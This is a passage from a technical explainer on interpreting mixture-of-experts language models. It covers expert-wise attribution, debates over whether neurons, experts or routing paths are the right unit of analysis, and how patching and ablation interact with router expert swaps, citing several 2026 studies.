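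Normalisation also makes it harder to trace a score back to earlier components. For example, suppose the query is (1, 0) and the key is (3, 0), ignoring the query's normalisation factor and $\sqrt{d_h}$. The key's root mean square is 2.12, so the score is 3/2.12 = 1.41. If another component adds (0, 4) to the key, the product with the query is still 3, but the root mean square rises to 3.54 and the score falls to 0.85. This component lowers the score by 40%, even though its contribution in the QK form is zero.

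An analyst can hold $\sigma_K$ at its recorded value, as direct logit attribution does with the final normalisation scale. The contributions then add up to the score again, but the second component's share is zero, which hides its effect. ACC++ selects contributions to remove by adding and subtracting entries in a fixed table. To use it on a model with normalised keys, an analyst would have to recalculate $\sigma_K$ after each removal from the key side.

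## Mixture-of-experts: what should count as a unit

An MLP in GPT-2 applies the same weights to every token, so an analyst can describe it neuron by neuron. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces that MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. Researchers disagree about whether the unit to explain should be the neuron, the expert, or the sequence of experts that a token passes through.

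### The expert layer

Write $x$ for the vector that enters the layer at one position, after normalisation. The router is a matrix $W_R$ with one row per expert, and multiplying it by $x$ gives each expert a score. The layer runs the $k$ experts with the highest scores, written $T(x)$, and adds up their outputs with weights $g_i$:

$$s = W_R\,x, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Each expert is an ordinary MLP. In most current models it has the form

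$$E_i(x) = W_{\text{down}}^{i}\,h^{i}, \qquad h^{i} = \mathrm{swish}(W_{\text{gate}}^{i}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}^{i}x)$$

where swish is a smooth relative of ReLU. The entries of $h^i$ are the expert's neurons.

The weights $g_i$ usually come from a softmax over the scores, but models differ in which scores they include. Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the layer runs two of them. A softmax over all four scores gives the chosen experts weights of 0.64 and 0.24, while a softmax over the two chosen scores gives 0.73 and 0.27. Code that rebuilds the layer with the wrong version returns a vector with the right direction but the wrong length.

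Some models also have shared experts, which process every token without going through the router. The layer adds their outputs to the sum. Training normally penalises uneven use of the routed experts, so each one processes very roughly the share of tokens in the last column:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Average share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 25% |
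| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 128 | 8 | 1 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 1 | 3.1% |

### Splitting a prediction by expert

The layer still adds one vector, $y$, to the residual stream, so the logit lens and direct logit attribution work as they do in GPT-2. Because $y$ is itself a sum, the attribution also splits by expert. The contribution of expert $i$ to token $t$ is

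$$\frac{g_i\;u_t \cdot \big(E_i(x) - \mu(E_i(x))\big)}{\sigma(x^{L})}$$

In the two-number example from the first section, an MLP wrote (2, 1) and contributed 0.2 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". Suppose the MLP were an expert layer in which one expert outputs (4, 0) with weight 0.75 and another outputs (−4, 4) with weight 0.25. After weighting, they write (3, 0) and (−1, 1), which add up to the same (2, 1). The first expert contributes 0.6 to the lead and the second −0.4, so the layer's total doesn't show that two larger effects partly cancel. An analyst who forgets the weights or leaves out a shared expert can notice the mistake, because the contributions no longer add up to the logit.

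### Neurons that run on only some tokens

A neuron has no value on a token that the router sends to other experts, so its average depends on whether the analyst skips those tokens or counts them as zeros. If a neuron averages 2.0 on the tokens its expert processes, and the expert processes 12.5% of all tokens, the first method gives 2.0 and the second gives 0.25. Mean ablation gives different results with the two averages and raises no error with either, but only 2.0 is a typical value for a token on which the neuron runs.

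There is even less data for comparing neurons in different experts. If OLMoE's router chose experts independently of the text, any given pair of experts would share only 1.4% of tokens. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a pair would share less than one token in 1,000.

A sparse autoencoder trained on one expert's neurons in OLMoE needs about eight times as much text as one trained on a dense MLP (one without experts) to get the same number of activations, and more if the expert is rarely chosen. Those activations also come only from tokens routed to that expert. If an expert processes only LaTeX, the typesetting language, the autoencoder can store "this is LaTeX" in its bias instead of in a feature, because it is true of all the training data. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream avoids these problems, because the stream has a value at every token.

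### The case for neurons and experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models are easier to interpret than dense ones. They compared six models of each kind on 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and import statements in code. For each concept and each MLP or expert, they trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to between one and 64 neurons. A probe on a single neuron should work well if the concept has its own neuron, but it should need more neurons if they are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things.

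The probes were scored by F1, which combines precision (the share of tokens marked positive that are positive) with recall (the share of positive tokens that the probe finds). Probes on experts often came close to their best score with a single neuron, and their lead over probes on dense models was largest with single-neuron probes. OLMoE also scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which has a similar total size but uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that run a smaller share of their experts scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B runs a smaller share than Mixtral and scored above it.

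Two features of the design favour the expert models. The first is that the study compares the best layer of a dense model with the best single expert in any layer of an expert model. That gives 32 candidates in OLMo-7B, 1,024 in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The highest of 6,144 noisy scores will tend to beat the highest of 32 even if experts are no better on average. Mixtral, which routes less sparsely, has only 256 candidates, so the number of candidates could also explain part of the rise in scores with sparser routing.

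Filtering tokens can also make a probe's F1 score misleading. Herbst and colleagues collect 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them positive, and keep only those that the router sent to the expert being studied. For an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B, this leaves about 310 tokens, 78 of them for testing. Positive and negative tokens are equal in number only before the filtering. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are positive, a probe that labels every token positive has an F1 of 0.95.

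A high score within one expert also ignores the tokens routed to other experts. If a neuron marks a concept perfectly within its expert, but the expert receives only a quarter of that concept's tokens, the neuron's F1 over the whole text is 0.4. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting. A fairer comparison would divide a dense model's tokens into groups of similar size and coherence, and report the score from the best group there too.

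Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, offer some support that does not depend on this filter. They looked for neurons that detect particular two-word phrases and checked whether each selected neuron activated most strongly on its phrase. This was true for 20.1% of phrases in Gemma 4 26B-A4B and almost none in dense models. But a mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons to choose from, so this result does not show that its typical neuron is cleaner either.

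Herbst and colleagues then treat whole experts as units. They measure an expert's activity by the length of its weighted output, $g_i\lVert E_i(x)\rVert$, because an expert that the router selects may still output almost nothing. A language model reads 20 snippets drawn from those where this length is greatest, along with the tokens that the expert promotes there, and describes the expert in one sentence. A second language model uses the description to distinguish 10 more such snippets from 10 on which other experts were active. On this test, most experts in the 14 layers they examined, from three models, scored above 0.8. One expert in OLMoE's last layer closes LaTeX brackets, and one in an earlier layer continues patents and legal documents.

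They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks and do not specialise in broad subjects or single tokens. As further evidence, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far the tokens that each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. The difference was much larger with 5,000 groups, but part of this gap comes from the measure itself, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can only rise or stay the same when groups are split into smaller ones. The sharp increase in the late layers is better evidence.

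To check that the labels describe what experts do, they tested 30 experts in OLMoE on 20 new sentences each. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should be active at "the" and promote "room". The expert was usually among the top eight contributors to the target word. However, OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, and the other 56 contribute zero. So an expert reaches the top eight whenever the router chooses it and its contribution is positive.

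On sentences written for other experts, the router skipped the tested expert 80% of the time, but it skips an average expert 87.5% of the time anyway. The experiment still shows that the labels predict when the router will choose an expert, though it provides less evidence about what the expert contributes once chosen.

### The case against coherent experts

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that an expert combines unrelated functions. A layer has far fewer experts than there are narrow topics and constructions in text, so each expert has to handle many of them. They give two reasons to expect dissimilar ones to share an expert. Topics that rarely occur together can use the same neurons without much interference, and the penalty for uneven use of experts pushes tokens from a single text, which is usually about one subject, towards different experts.

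To find out what makes the router choose an expert, they use features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. They define a margin for each expert and estimate how much each feature adds to it:

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i, \qquad c_{if} = z_f\;d_f^{\top}\,\nabla_x m_i$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts, which expert $i$'s score must exceed. The feature's activation is $z_f$, and $d_f$ is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. As in attribution patching, the gradient replaces an ablation. The method ranks features by how much larger their positive contributions are on tokens routed to the expert than on other tokens, and assigns each feature to at most one expert.

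A language model described each expert's 20 highest-ranked features, and the descriptions were sorted into about 50 clusters. An expert with a single subject should have all 20 features in one cluster. Each expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for random assignment. One expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and spices.

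We can't tell from these counts how coherent an expert is. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If the sizes differ, random features would occupy fewer clusters, so the experts might be closer to random than they look. But requiring a coherent expert's features to fall in one cluster is too strict. An expert that closes brackets might respond to features for equations, code and citations, which fall into different clusters even though the expert does the same task in each.

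Assigning each feature to only one expert could also distort the result. If a feature helps the router choose five experts, it is assigned to one, and the other four may look more scattered without it. A better baseline would draw 20 features at random from those assigned to any expert in the same layer.

Classifiers that predict the router's choice give stronger evidence that routing depends on many features. In layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.28 with one active autoencoder feature per token and 0.79 with all 128. The features come from the residual stream before the layer's attention block, but the router's input comes from after it, so these scores may understate how predictable routing is. The results also depend on how well the autoencoder reconstructs the stream. In layer 16, where reconstruction was worst, the features predicted routing less well than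 the stream's raw coordinates did.

### The case for paths across layers

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, also find that single experts mix unrelated things. They propose to study the sequence of experts that a token visits. Their argument starts from the fact that the router is linear, so it can read only some directions of its input. The singular value decomposition $W_R = U\Sigma V^{\top}$ identifies these directions, and a projection splits the vector into two perpendicular parts:

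$$x^{\text{vis}} = VV^{\top}x, \qquad x^{\text{blind}} = x - x^{\text{vis}}, \qquad W_R\,x^{\text{blind}} = 0$$

The part of the hidden state visible to the router is called the control signal, and the rest is called the content. The control signal takes up at most 32 of the 2,880 dimensions in gpt-oss-20b and at most 64 of the 2,048 in OLMoE. The experts read both parts.

The split is exact for the vector that the router multiplies, but only approximate for the residual stream before normalisation. Changing the content in the residual stream also changes the normalisation scale, which scales all the router's scores by the same factor. If the router has no bias term, it still selects the same experts, but their weights $g_i$ change.

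Ye and colleagues trained probes on both parts in six models to predict which expert gets the highest score:

| Probe reads | Accuracy for the current layer | Accuracy for the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Control signal | about 99% | about 35% |
| Content | about 67% | about 65–75% |

They infer that experts turn the content at one layer into the control signal for the next. The content also predicts the current layer's choice of experts in two cases out of three, although it cannot influence that choice, so a probe's success here does not prove that the content plays a causal role. They also report that most of the information about the text's language and the token's identity and position is in the content. This is partly expected, because the content has many times more dimensions than the control signal. A random subspace as small as the control signal would have been a useful comparison.

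The path analysis used gpt-oss-20b and about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text. It recorded the top expert at each of layers 8 to 16 and grouped tokens that had the same sequence of experts. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in three languages. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed visibly different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day. These contexts also come from different kinds of text, so the paths may partly reflect the kind of text rather than the colon's role.

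To test whether the control signal is responsible, they sorted each part of the vector into 32 clusters per layer and grouped tokens that shared a cluster in all nine layers. An automated rater found at least 95% of the groups interpretable, whether they were based on the control signal, the content or the whole vector. But groups based on content mostly repeated one word, with an average of 1.1 different tokens in a sample of 10, and groups based on the whole vector averaged 1.4. Groups based on the control signal averaged 4.3 and contained different words with related meanings.

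The nine layers allow about 35 trillion paths, far more than the number of tokens in the study. Tokens that share a path are likely to be similar, but the examples do not show how many tokens share a path with another token. The method also ignores three of the four experts that process each token. Paths are therefore a good way to find related tokens, but they record only part of the computation.

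### Do the findings conflict?

The studies mostly measured different things:

| Proposed unit | Measurement | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | How well a few neurons mark a concept | Those routed to the best expert |
| Expert | Whether one sentence describes it | Those with the longest writes |
| Set of features per expert | What raises the router's score | Routed and unrouted ones |
| Path | Whether tokens with the same path are related | Those that share a path |

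Each neuron in an expert can respond to a single concept even if the expert as a whole responds to unrelated ones, as when one neuron is for brackets and another is for spices. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point when they distinguish an expert's weights from the router's decisions.

The studies disagree about whether a single sentence can describe an expert. When Lasy and colleagues applied the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues to OLMoE, it scored 0.31 on average instead of above 0.8. Their own method, which describes an expert from 45 features, scored 0.60. On gpt-oss-20b, the two methods scored 0.38 and 0.49, respectively.

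Much of the drop from 0.8 comes from differences in the test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while Lasy and colleagues used 15 positive and 85 negative ones. A label that matches 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones has an F1 of 0.80 on the first mix and 0.55 on the second. Lasy and colleagues also set stricter rules for what counts as a match and included any snippet with a token routed to the expert, even if the expert's output for that token was small.

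This last difference matters most for the dispute. With the older labelling method, 19% of OLMoE's experts scored zero in the stricter test because their descriptions were too narrow. Herbst and colleagues had seen the same problem in their own failures. For one expert, "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 snippets, so the label mentioned only abbreviations and missed the beginnings of words such as "jungle". A label can therefore describe an expert's strongest writes correctly and still miss most of the tokens the expert processes. Scoring labels on a random sample of the tokens routed to each expert, weighted by the length of each write, would show whether the missed tokens matter.

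The results on token identity also seem to conflict, but both can be true. In layer 11 of OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues could predict routing from the current token alone with an F1 of 0.56, while Ye and colleagues found little information about token identity in the control signal. If a router sends every comma and a thousand other tokens to one expert, the expert can be predicted from the token, even though knowing the expert reveals very little about which token it received.

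An analyst does not have to settle the dispute to do attribution on a single prompt, because what the expert writes on that prompt can be computed exactly, whatever the expert does on other texts. But a label derived from one set of texts may be wrong when used to explain the expert's behaviour on another.

### Transcoders for expert layers

A transcoder can imitate a single expert, but it needs enough of that expert's tokens for training. It can also imitate the whole layer, including the router, since $y$ still depends only on $x$. However, the layer's output can jump when a small change in $x$ makes one expert replace another, whereas a ReLU transcoder's output is continuous. A transcoder that keeps only its strongest features can also produce jumps, but it would have to learn to produce them in the right places.

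The layer also has many neurons for a transcoder to imitate. Shabalin and Piotrowski count 131,584 in one layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, including 512 in the shared expert. A typical transcoder for a model of this size has 262,144 features, about two per neuron. That would be about enough to give each neuron one feature for its positive activations and one for its negative activations, in which case the analyst could simply use the neurons.

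To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two such transcoders on layer 26 of the base version of this model. They counted a feature as a copy of a neuron if both the direction it reads and the direction it writes had a cosine similarity above 0.7 to that neuron's:

| Starting weights | Features that copy a neuron | Neurons with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 15.8% | 25.6% |
| Taken from the neurons | 30.7% | 44.0% |

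Even with a head start, the transcoder copied fewer than half the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron. Meeting that minimum in this layer would take about 526,000 features, so their advice in practice rules out transcoders for expert models. They base it mainly on dense models, since they tested only one expert layer. A feature that matches no neuron could also be a useful combination of several neurons, although in their dense models such features were less stable between training runs.

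### Attribution graphs built from neurons

A poor transcoder is easy to overlook in an attribution graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that the error nodes make the replacement model reproduce the original output exactly on the prompt being analyzed. An exact match therefore does not show that the transcoders have learned the expert layers. The analyst has to check how much influence passes through the error nodes.

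Shabalin and Piotrowski built graphs directly from neurons. They tried this on two Qwen base models, one with 512 routed experts per layer and one with 256, and inspected a few graphs by hand. In many layers one expert dominated, and its neurons had similar themes. Neurons in the shared expert also mattered, but they were largely polysemantic.

They then measured how unevenly influence was spread across experts in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using 23 short prompts that included code, arithmetic and factual questions. The Gini index, which is 0 when all experts have equal influence and close to 1 when one has nearly all of it, averaged 0.92 within a layer. It would have been 0.62 if the eight chosen experts had shared the influence equally at each token. The top two experts had more than half of the routed experts' total influence.

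This concentration fits the view of experts as units, but it does not contradict Lasy and colleagues. An expert that handles brackets in one prompt and spices in another would look coherent in both graphs. Telling the two views apart would require comparing the same expert's neurons across many prompts.

The shared expert is a problem for every proposal based on routing. In most layers of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, it had about half of the influence or more, and in the last five layers no routed neurons remained after pruning. Shabalin and Piotrowski say this could mean either that the routed experts matter less in some layers or that the graphs measure their influence badly. If the figures are right, a routing path or a list of features that drive the router leaves out at least half of what many layers do. But the shared expert applies the same weights to every token, so an analyst could train an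 ordinary transcoder on it alone. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that transcoder would have only 512 neurons to imitate.

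## Mixture-of-experts: interventions that change the route

In GPT-2, a patch changes the inputs to later sublayers, but those sublayers still apply the same weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, a patch can also shift a later router's scores enough that it selects different experts. The measured effect then reflects both the patched information and the use of different weights.

### A small patch that swaps an expert

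Suppose a layer has three experts, A, B and C, and runs the two with the highest scores. On one prompt the scores are 2.00, 1.00 and 0.98, so the layer runs A and B. A softmax over their scores gives them weights of 0.731 and 0.269. At full weight, A would raise the lead of "Paris" over "Rome" by 1, B would raise it by 2, and C would lower it by 1. The layer therefore adds 0.731 × 1 + 0.269 × 2 = 1.269 to the lead.

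A researcher now patches an activation in an earlier layer, which lowers B's score to 0.99 and raises C's to 1.00. To keep the example simple, assume that each expert's own output stays the same. The layer now runs A and C, and its contribution falls to 0.462. Forcing the layer to run one pair or the other separates the two influences:

| | Layer runs A and B | Layer runs A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Scores before the patch | 1.269 | 0.470 |
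| Scores after the patch | 1.267 | 0.462 |

Almost all of the 0.807 drop comes from the swap. The two experts were nearly tied, and the patched activation changed which one the router chose. An analyst who sees only the total might wrongly conclude that the activation holds important information about the answer.

A smaller patch might not have a smaller effect. When B and C tie, they have the same weight $g$, so swapping them changes the layer's output by $g\,(E_C(x) - E_B(x))$, however small the patch that broke the tie. This change tends to be smaller in models that run more experts. If the weights sum to one, the lowest of eight is at most 0.125 and the lower of two is at most 0.5. But one patch can cause swaps in several later layers.

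### Why gradients miss the swap

Attribution patching estimates an effect by multiplying the change in an activation by a gradient. In the example, expert C is not running, so the gradient with respect to its score is zero. The gradient for B's score is 0.197, so a fall of 0.01 gives an estimated effect of −0.002. This would be correct if the layer kept running A and B, but the fall makes it run C instead of B, and the true effect is −0.807. In models that apply the softmax to all the scores before choosing experts, C's score does have a gradient, because it affects the weights of A and B, but the calculation still leaves out C's output.

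Taking gradients at more points between the original and the patched activation doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, write the total change along such a path as

$$f(1) - f(0) = \int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt + \sum_j \big[f(\tau_j^{+}) - f(\tau_j^{-})\big]$$

where $f(t)$ is the output measure at point $t$ and each $\tau_j$ is a point where a router switches experts. Sampling more gradients gives a better estimate of the integral but never includes the jumps. In the example, the integral is −0.004 and the jump is −0.803.

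To see how much this matters in practice, they used multiple-choice questions and two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B. At the last token, they replaced an active expert with an inactive one in one, two or three layers. They then measured how far the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival moved, and compared this with several predictions. The average errors on 56 questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro were:

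| Prediction | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 0.122 | 0.300 |
| Attribution patching | 0.068 | 0.148 |
| First and second derivatives at five points | 0.063 | 0.114 |
| Xu and colleagues' predictor | 0.025 | 0.060 |

The gradient methods had an advantage here that they lack in ordinary patching, because Xu and colleagues specified which expert would replace which and took gradients along a path from the old expert's output to the new one's. The gradients could therefore miss only the switches in later layers, while ordinary attribution patching would miss the first switch too.

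Replacing experts often changed which experts later layers chose. When Xu and colleagues replaced experts in two or three layers at once, at least one other layer changed its choice of experts in 91.5% of cases on Qwen3.6 and 83.5% on Gemma 4. They then reran 24 questions while forcing the later layers to keep their original experts. The error of the five-point method fell from 0.055 to 0.0002 on Qwen3.6 and from 0.122 to 0.001 on Gemma 4. When routes could change, using twenty points instead of five barely changed the error. These two tests are good evidence that the switches cause the error.

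Their own predictor estimates the switches instead of differentiating through them. It records every router's scores on the original prompt and the outputs of candidate experts that did not run. From these it estimates how a replacement shifts the scores in each later layer, then applies the model's real selection rule to the shifted scores. It makes this estimate twice, once letting the routers choose freely and once keeping the original experts, and adds the difference between the two results to an estimate from first and second derivatives.

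On Qwen3.6, the predictor found 79% of the five largest effects among 32 combinations of replacements, compared with 54% for attribution patching. On Gemma 4, the figures were 83% and 63%. The predictor currently takes more computation than running the replacements themselves, so running them is better when the list of candidates is short. Using attribution patching to draw up that list is risky because it missed more than a third of the largest effects in both models.

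### Letting routes change or holding them

An analyst can run a patching experiment with free or fixed routes. With free routes, every router after the patch selects experts again, so the result is the patch's total effect. Claims about how the model would behave if the activation had the patched value need this method. With fixed routes, the analyst records which experts ran originally and forces the later layers to use them again. The result shows how the patched information acts through those experts, and claims about what a particular set of experts does with some information need this method instead.

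Holding the routes fixed puts the model in a state it might never reach by itself. In the example, the layer runs B on a vector that the router would have sent to C instead. If the patch is large, B may receive a vector unlike any it processed in training, and its output is then weak evidence of how B normally functions.

Researchers also have to decide whether to fix only the choice of experts or their routing weights as well. Xu and colleagues fixed the choice and let the weights change with the intervention. In the example, this gives an effect of −0.002, while fixing both gives exactly zero.

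Subtracting the fixed-route effect from the total effect gives an ambiguous measure of the share due to routing, as the table of four combinations shows. The effect of swapping the experts is 0.799 with the old scores and 0.805 with the new ones. These figures are close only because the experts' outputs stayed the same. They could be far apart if B and C responded differently to the patched vector. Xu and colleagues also caution that fixing the routes changes the effect that the experiment measures.

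Averages can make routing look less important than it is. In the 24-question test, fixing the later routes reduced the average size of the effects by only 9% on Qwen3.6 and 7% on Gemma 4. But on Qwen3.6, individual effects changed by 0.058 on average, more than half the average effect of 0.108. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average size.

### Tracing a fact to one expert

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, asked whether recalling a fact depends on a single expert. They used prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how far the true answer, "Virginia", led a false one, "Milan". As in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing of GPT-J, they added noise to the subject, then restored the noise-free output of one expert layer at the last token and measured how much of that lead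 returned. They used 128 facts to choose the layer and the expert, then tested that choice on 128 others.

To test single experts, they defined an expert's contribution as the layer's output minus the output without that expert, leaving the other experts' weights unchanged. Their patch removes the expert's contribution from the noisy run and adds the one from the noise-free run. If the expert ran only in the noise-free run, the patch adds a contribution without removing one. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight experts per token, the layer's output is then the sum of nine contributions, which normal routing never produces. The method holds the route fixed only in the layer under study, so the patch can still change the routes in later layers.

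| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected layer and expert | Layer 44, expert 69 | Layer 19, expert 6 |
| Lead regained from the whole layer | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Lead regained from the expert | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Expert's advantage over other active experts | 0.40 | −0.18 |

Expert 69 accounts for about half of what its layer restores, but the layer restores little. The noise had reduced the lead by about 5.7, of which the whole layer recovered 16% and the expert 8%. The patch never made the true answer the model's top prediction.

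An expert might do well in this test only because the router gives it a large weight. Lu and colleagues therefore compared expert 69 with whichever other active expert had the closest weight on the same fact. Expert 69 restored 0.51 and the matched expert 0.05. After they scaled both patches to the same length, the figures were 0.24 and 0.05. Patch length therefore explains much, but not all, of expert 69's advantage.

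Weight matching fails in Mixtral, which runs only two experts per token. When expert 6 is active, the only other active expert has to serve as both the random control and the weight-matched control, even if its weight is very different. The comparison then shows only which of the two restores more. Lu and colleagues could still scale the two patches to equal length, and expert 6 again restored less than the other expert (0.05 against 0.11).

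They therefore tested pairs of experts in Mixtral. The pair that the router chose in the noise-free run restored 0.30 more than random pairs from the same layer. The random pairs are a weaker control than they appear, because the noisy and noise-free runs used the same two experts on 58 of the 128 facts. In those cases, 15 of the 27 other possible pairs contain only experts that neither run used, so patching them does nothing.

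On the remaining 70 facts, the noise had changed the route, so Lu and colleagues could compare the chosen pair with other pairs of experts that had run at least once. The chosen pair's advantage over the average alternative was 0.18. This supports the claim that the pair matters as a set, though the chosen pair was not compared with the best alternative.

The two models also differ in training and vocabulary, and Lu and colleagues kept different facts for each. The results therefore do not show that a model with many small experts stores facts in single experts while a model with a few large ones spreads each fact across several.

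### Replacing the router's scores

A researcher can also patch the router directly. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, asked models to judge whether a step in a mathematical solution was correct, and during this task replaced the router's scores with those recorded on a different solution. The experts still processed the current solution's vectors, but the other solution's scores determined which experts ran and with what weights.

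Such an experiment needs a check that the chosen experts changed, because otherwise a small effect would mean little. In a test with 64 pairs of solutions, replacing the scores in one layer changed at least one chosen expert in 49 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 63 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B and 61 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Nano. In a larger test with nine models, the rate ranged from 35% in OLMoE to 93% in Qwen3.6. A route counts as changed in these figures even if only one expert with a low weight differs.

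Despite these changes, the average effect on the judgement in the 64-pair test was close to zero. For Gemma 4, this was because changing the route shifted individual judgements in opposite directions. When Du and colleagues copied scores from correct solutions into runs on erroneous ones, the model's preference for the answer "incorrect" changed by an average of 0.111, ignoring direction. It rose in 30 cases and fell in 33, so the average change with direction included was only 0.001.

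In the main experiment, with 290 pairs, replacing the router's scores in one layer throughout the step had at most 6% of the effect of replacing the residual stream in that layer. Replacing them in every layer had 25% to 134% of that effect, depending on the model. Linear classifiers using the router's scores also ranked a random erroneous step above a random correct one 80% to 88% of the time in the eight models tested. The classifier results alone don't show that the models use the route to judge correctness.

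Du and colleagues first measure how far each judgement moves towards the label of the solution that supplied the scores. They show that this movement can occur even when the intervention carries no information about correctness. Suppose a model's preference for "incorrect" is 1 on an erroneous solution and −1 on a correct one. An intervention that only disrupts the model might change both values to 0. Each judgement would then have moved by 1 towards the other solution's label.

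Their second measure keeps the judged solution the same and compares the effects of two sets of router scores, one from a correct step and one from an erroneous step of another problem. They found no clear difference in any of the nine models when they replaced the scores in a single layer, and a clear difference only in gpt-oss-20b when they replaced them in all layers. When they replaced the residual stream in one layer instead, they found a difference in eight of the nine models, so the measure can detect information about correctness when that information has an effect. The router's scores therefore contain information that classifiers can detect but that mostly did not affect the models' output through the choice of experts.

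### Forcing tokens onto a path

Ye and colleagues based their case for expert paths, discussed in the previous section, on observing which tokens share a path. In *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026), Athmaram, Rao and Ma tested whether forcing a token onto a path changes what the model writes. They ran words related to a topic through Qwen3-30B-A3B and noted the most common top expert in each layer. While the model generated text, they added a constant, usually 8, to the scores of those experts in the middle layers. As a control, they did the same for a path of random experts.

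One test used a colon in Python code, after which the model normally writes a data type such as "int". Forcing the model to use the path it takes for a colon in a time of day raised the share of digits in the generated text from 9% to 79%. With a random path, the share was 2%. Part of the increase occurs because a model that has just written one digit is likely to write another. Steering only the first four tokens still raised the share to 60%.

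Topics had a weaker effect. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words about seven times as likely as a random path did, but their probability was still only 0.8%, and the generated text hardly changed.

Athmaram and colleagues argue that their method changes which experts run but not what the experts receive, so any effect must come from the choice of experts. However, the inputs are strictly unchanged only in the first steered layer. The experts chosen there write different outputs to the residual stream, which changes the inputs to experts in later layers. The final effect still starts with the forced choice, but it includes these later changes.

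The added constant also distorts the weights. The top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42, but steering raises the target expert's weight to about 0.96. The other seven experts share the remaining 0.04, which nearly removes them. The random path partly controls for this because its experts receive the same constant.

Athmaram and colleagues also compared the religion path with random experts that run equally often or write vectors of similar length. Neither had the same effect, which suggests that it matters which experts are used. The evidence is weaker at more ordinary weights. With the target's weight set to 0.42 before rescaling, the probability of religious words was 3.5 times its normal level, but the rise on a second list of words was not statistically clear. A weight of 0.125 had no effect.

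### Removing a single expert

Ablating an expert can mean at least three things, and they give different results. In the opening example, an analyst could remove B in these ways:

| Method | Layer's contribution | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Set B's output to zero and keep A's weight | 0.731 | −0.538 |
| Remove B and rescale the weights, so that A has all of it | 1.000 | −0.269 |
| Stop the router from choosing B, so that C replaces it | 0.470 | −0.799 |

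Setting expert B's output to zero measures what that output contributed on a given prompt. Blocking B in the router causes another expert, C, to replace it, so the result measures how well the layer works with C instead of B. B may then seem important because C is harmful, or unimportant because C does the same job.

In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) used both methods on small models they had trained themselves, with about 80 million parameters and 1,024 single-neuron experts in each layer. On the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", setting one expert's weights to zero reduced the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%. In another test, blocking one expert reduced the probability of geographic words by 23%, while blocking a random expert changed nothing.

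Blocking a random expert is a weak control because it has no effect unless that expert was going to run. These models use at most 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts on a token, so a random expert has about a 1% chance of running. Two of the four experts that Ternovtsii and Bilak chose for their meaning also had almost no effect when blocked, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. The results show that single experts can matter in these models, but larger models have far bigger experts, and removing one of those is a different intervention.

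### Controls for a claim about an expert

Anyone who claims that a particular expert matters should record which experts ran in every layer, with and without the intervention. If the routes differ, the experiment needs a second version with fixed routes. It also helps to record how close the choice of experts was. *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) does this for small models with two active experts by measuring the gap between the scores of the second chosen expert and the best one left out. In the opening example, the gap is 0.02. The 16-bit format that many models run in can only represent numbers just above 1 in steps of about 0.008, so if the gap were slightly smaller, rounding alone could change which expert is chosen.

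The code should be tested separately by replacing an activation with the value it already had, which should change neither the route nor the output. When Du and colleagues did this, no judgements changed in any of their nine models.

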